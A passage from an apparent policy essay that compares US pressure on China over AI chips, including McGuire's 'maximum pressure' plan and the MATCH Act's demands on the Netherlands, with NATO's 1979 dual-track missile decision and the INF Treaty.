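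McGuire would use "maximum pressure" instead. He argues that if tighter export controls widened the American lead from eight months to as much as two years, China would want limits on American AI and would fear getting caught breaking them. He also expects superior American models to help detect a breach, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that verification is impossible. His plan could make China more willing to negotiate, but it could also convince Chinese leaders that the prize was too large to give up and that an agreement would keep China behind.

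### Arming and negotiating at once

NATO tried to combine pressure with negotiation in 1979. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach Western Europe but not the mainland United States. Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, worried that the Americans would negotiate limits on the missiles that threatened them and ignore those that threatened Europe.

On 12 December 1979 the allies made what became known as the dual-track decision. The United States would put 572 new missiles in five European countries from 1983, while offering the Soviet Union talks to limit such missiles on both sides. Allied officials planned the deployment in one NATO group and followed the negotiations in another, so European governments had a say in both.

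The eight years leading up to the INF Treaty were difficult. More than half a million people protested in The Hague in October 1983, and the Dutch government put off its final decision on hosting missiles until 1985. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks when the first missiles arrived, and some Soviet officials may have feared that a NATO exercise that November was cover for an attack. Talks resumed in 1985, the year Gorbachev took power, and led to the treaty in 1987, and the 48 missiles meant for the Netherlands never arrived.

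Supporters of the decision say deploying the missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Sceptics give more credit to Gorbachev, who wanted to cut military spending. Both probably mattered, since earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same missiles and refused a deal. The decision shows that an alliance can arm, consult its members and negotiate with an authoritarian rival at the same time without breaking up.

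An AI version would be harder in some ways. Inspectors could count missiles, and a few hidden ones would not have decided a war. Several European leaders also wanted an American response to the SS-20, whereas the pressure to restrict ASML came from Washington. The Dutch could delay deploying missiles for years without punishment, but under the MATCH Act they would have only months to adopt American controls.

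The main difference is that NATO offered to limit or cancel its own missiles if the Soviet Union gave up the SS-20, on terms the allies had helped to set. McGuire would keep export controls out of any AI talks, so China could not get them eased by accepting inspectors. Trump has done almost the reverse, allowing H200 sales to China for a share of the revenue without asking for any limit on its AI. Under either approach, the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments would have no say in what China had to do to get the technology, even though their companies are giving up sales to withhold it.
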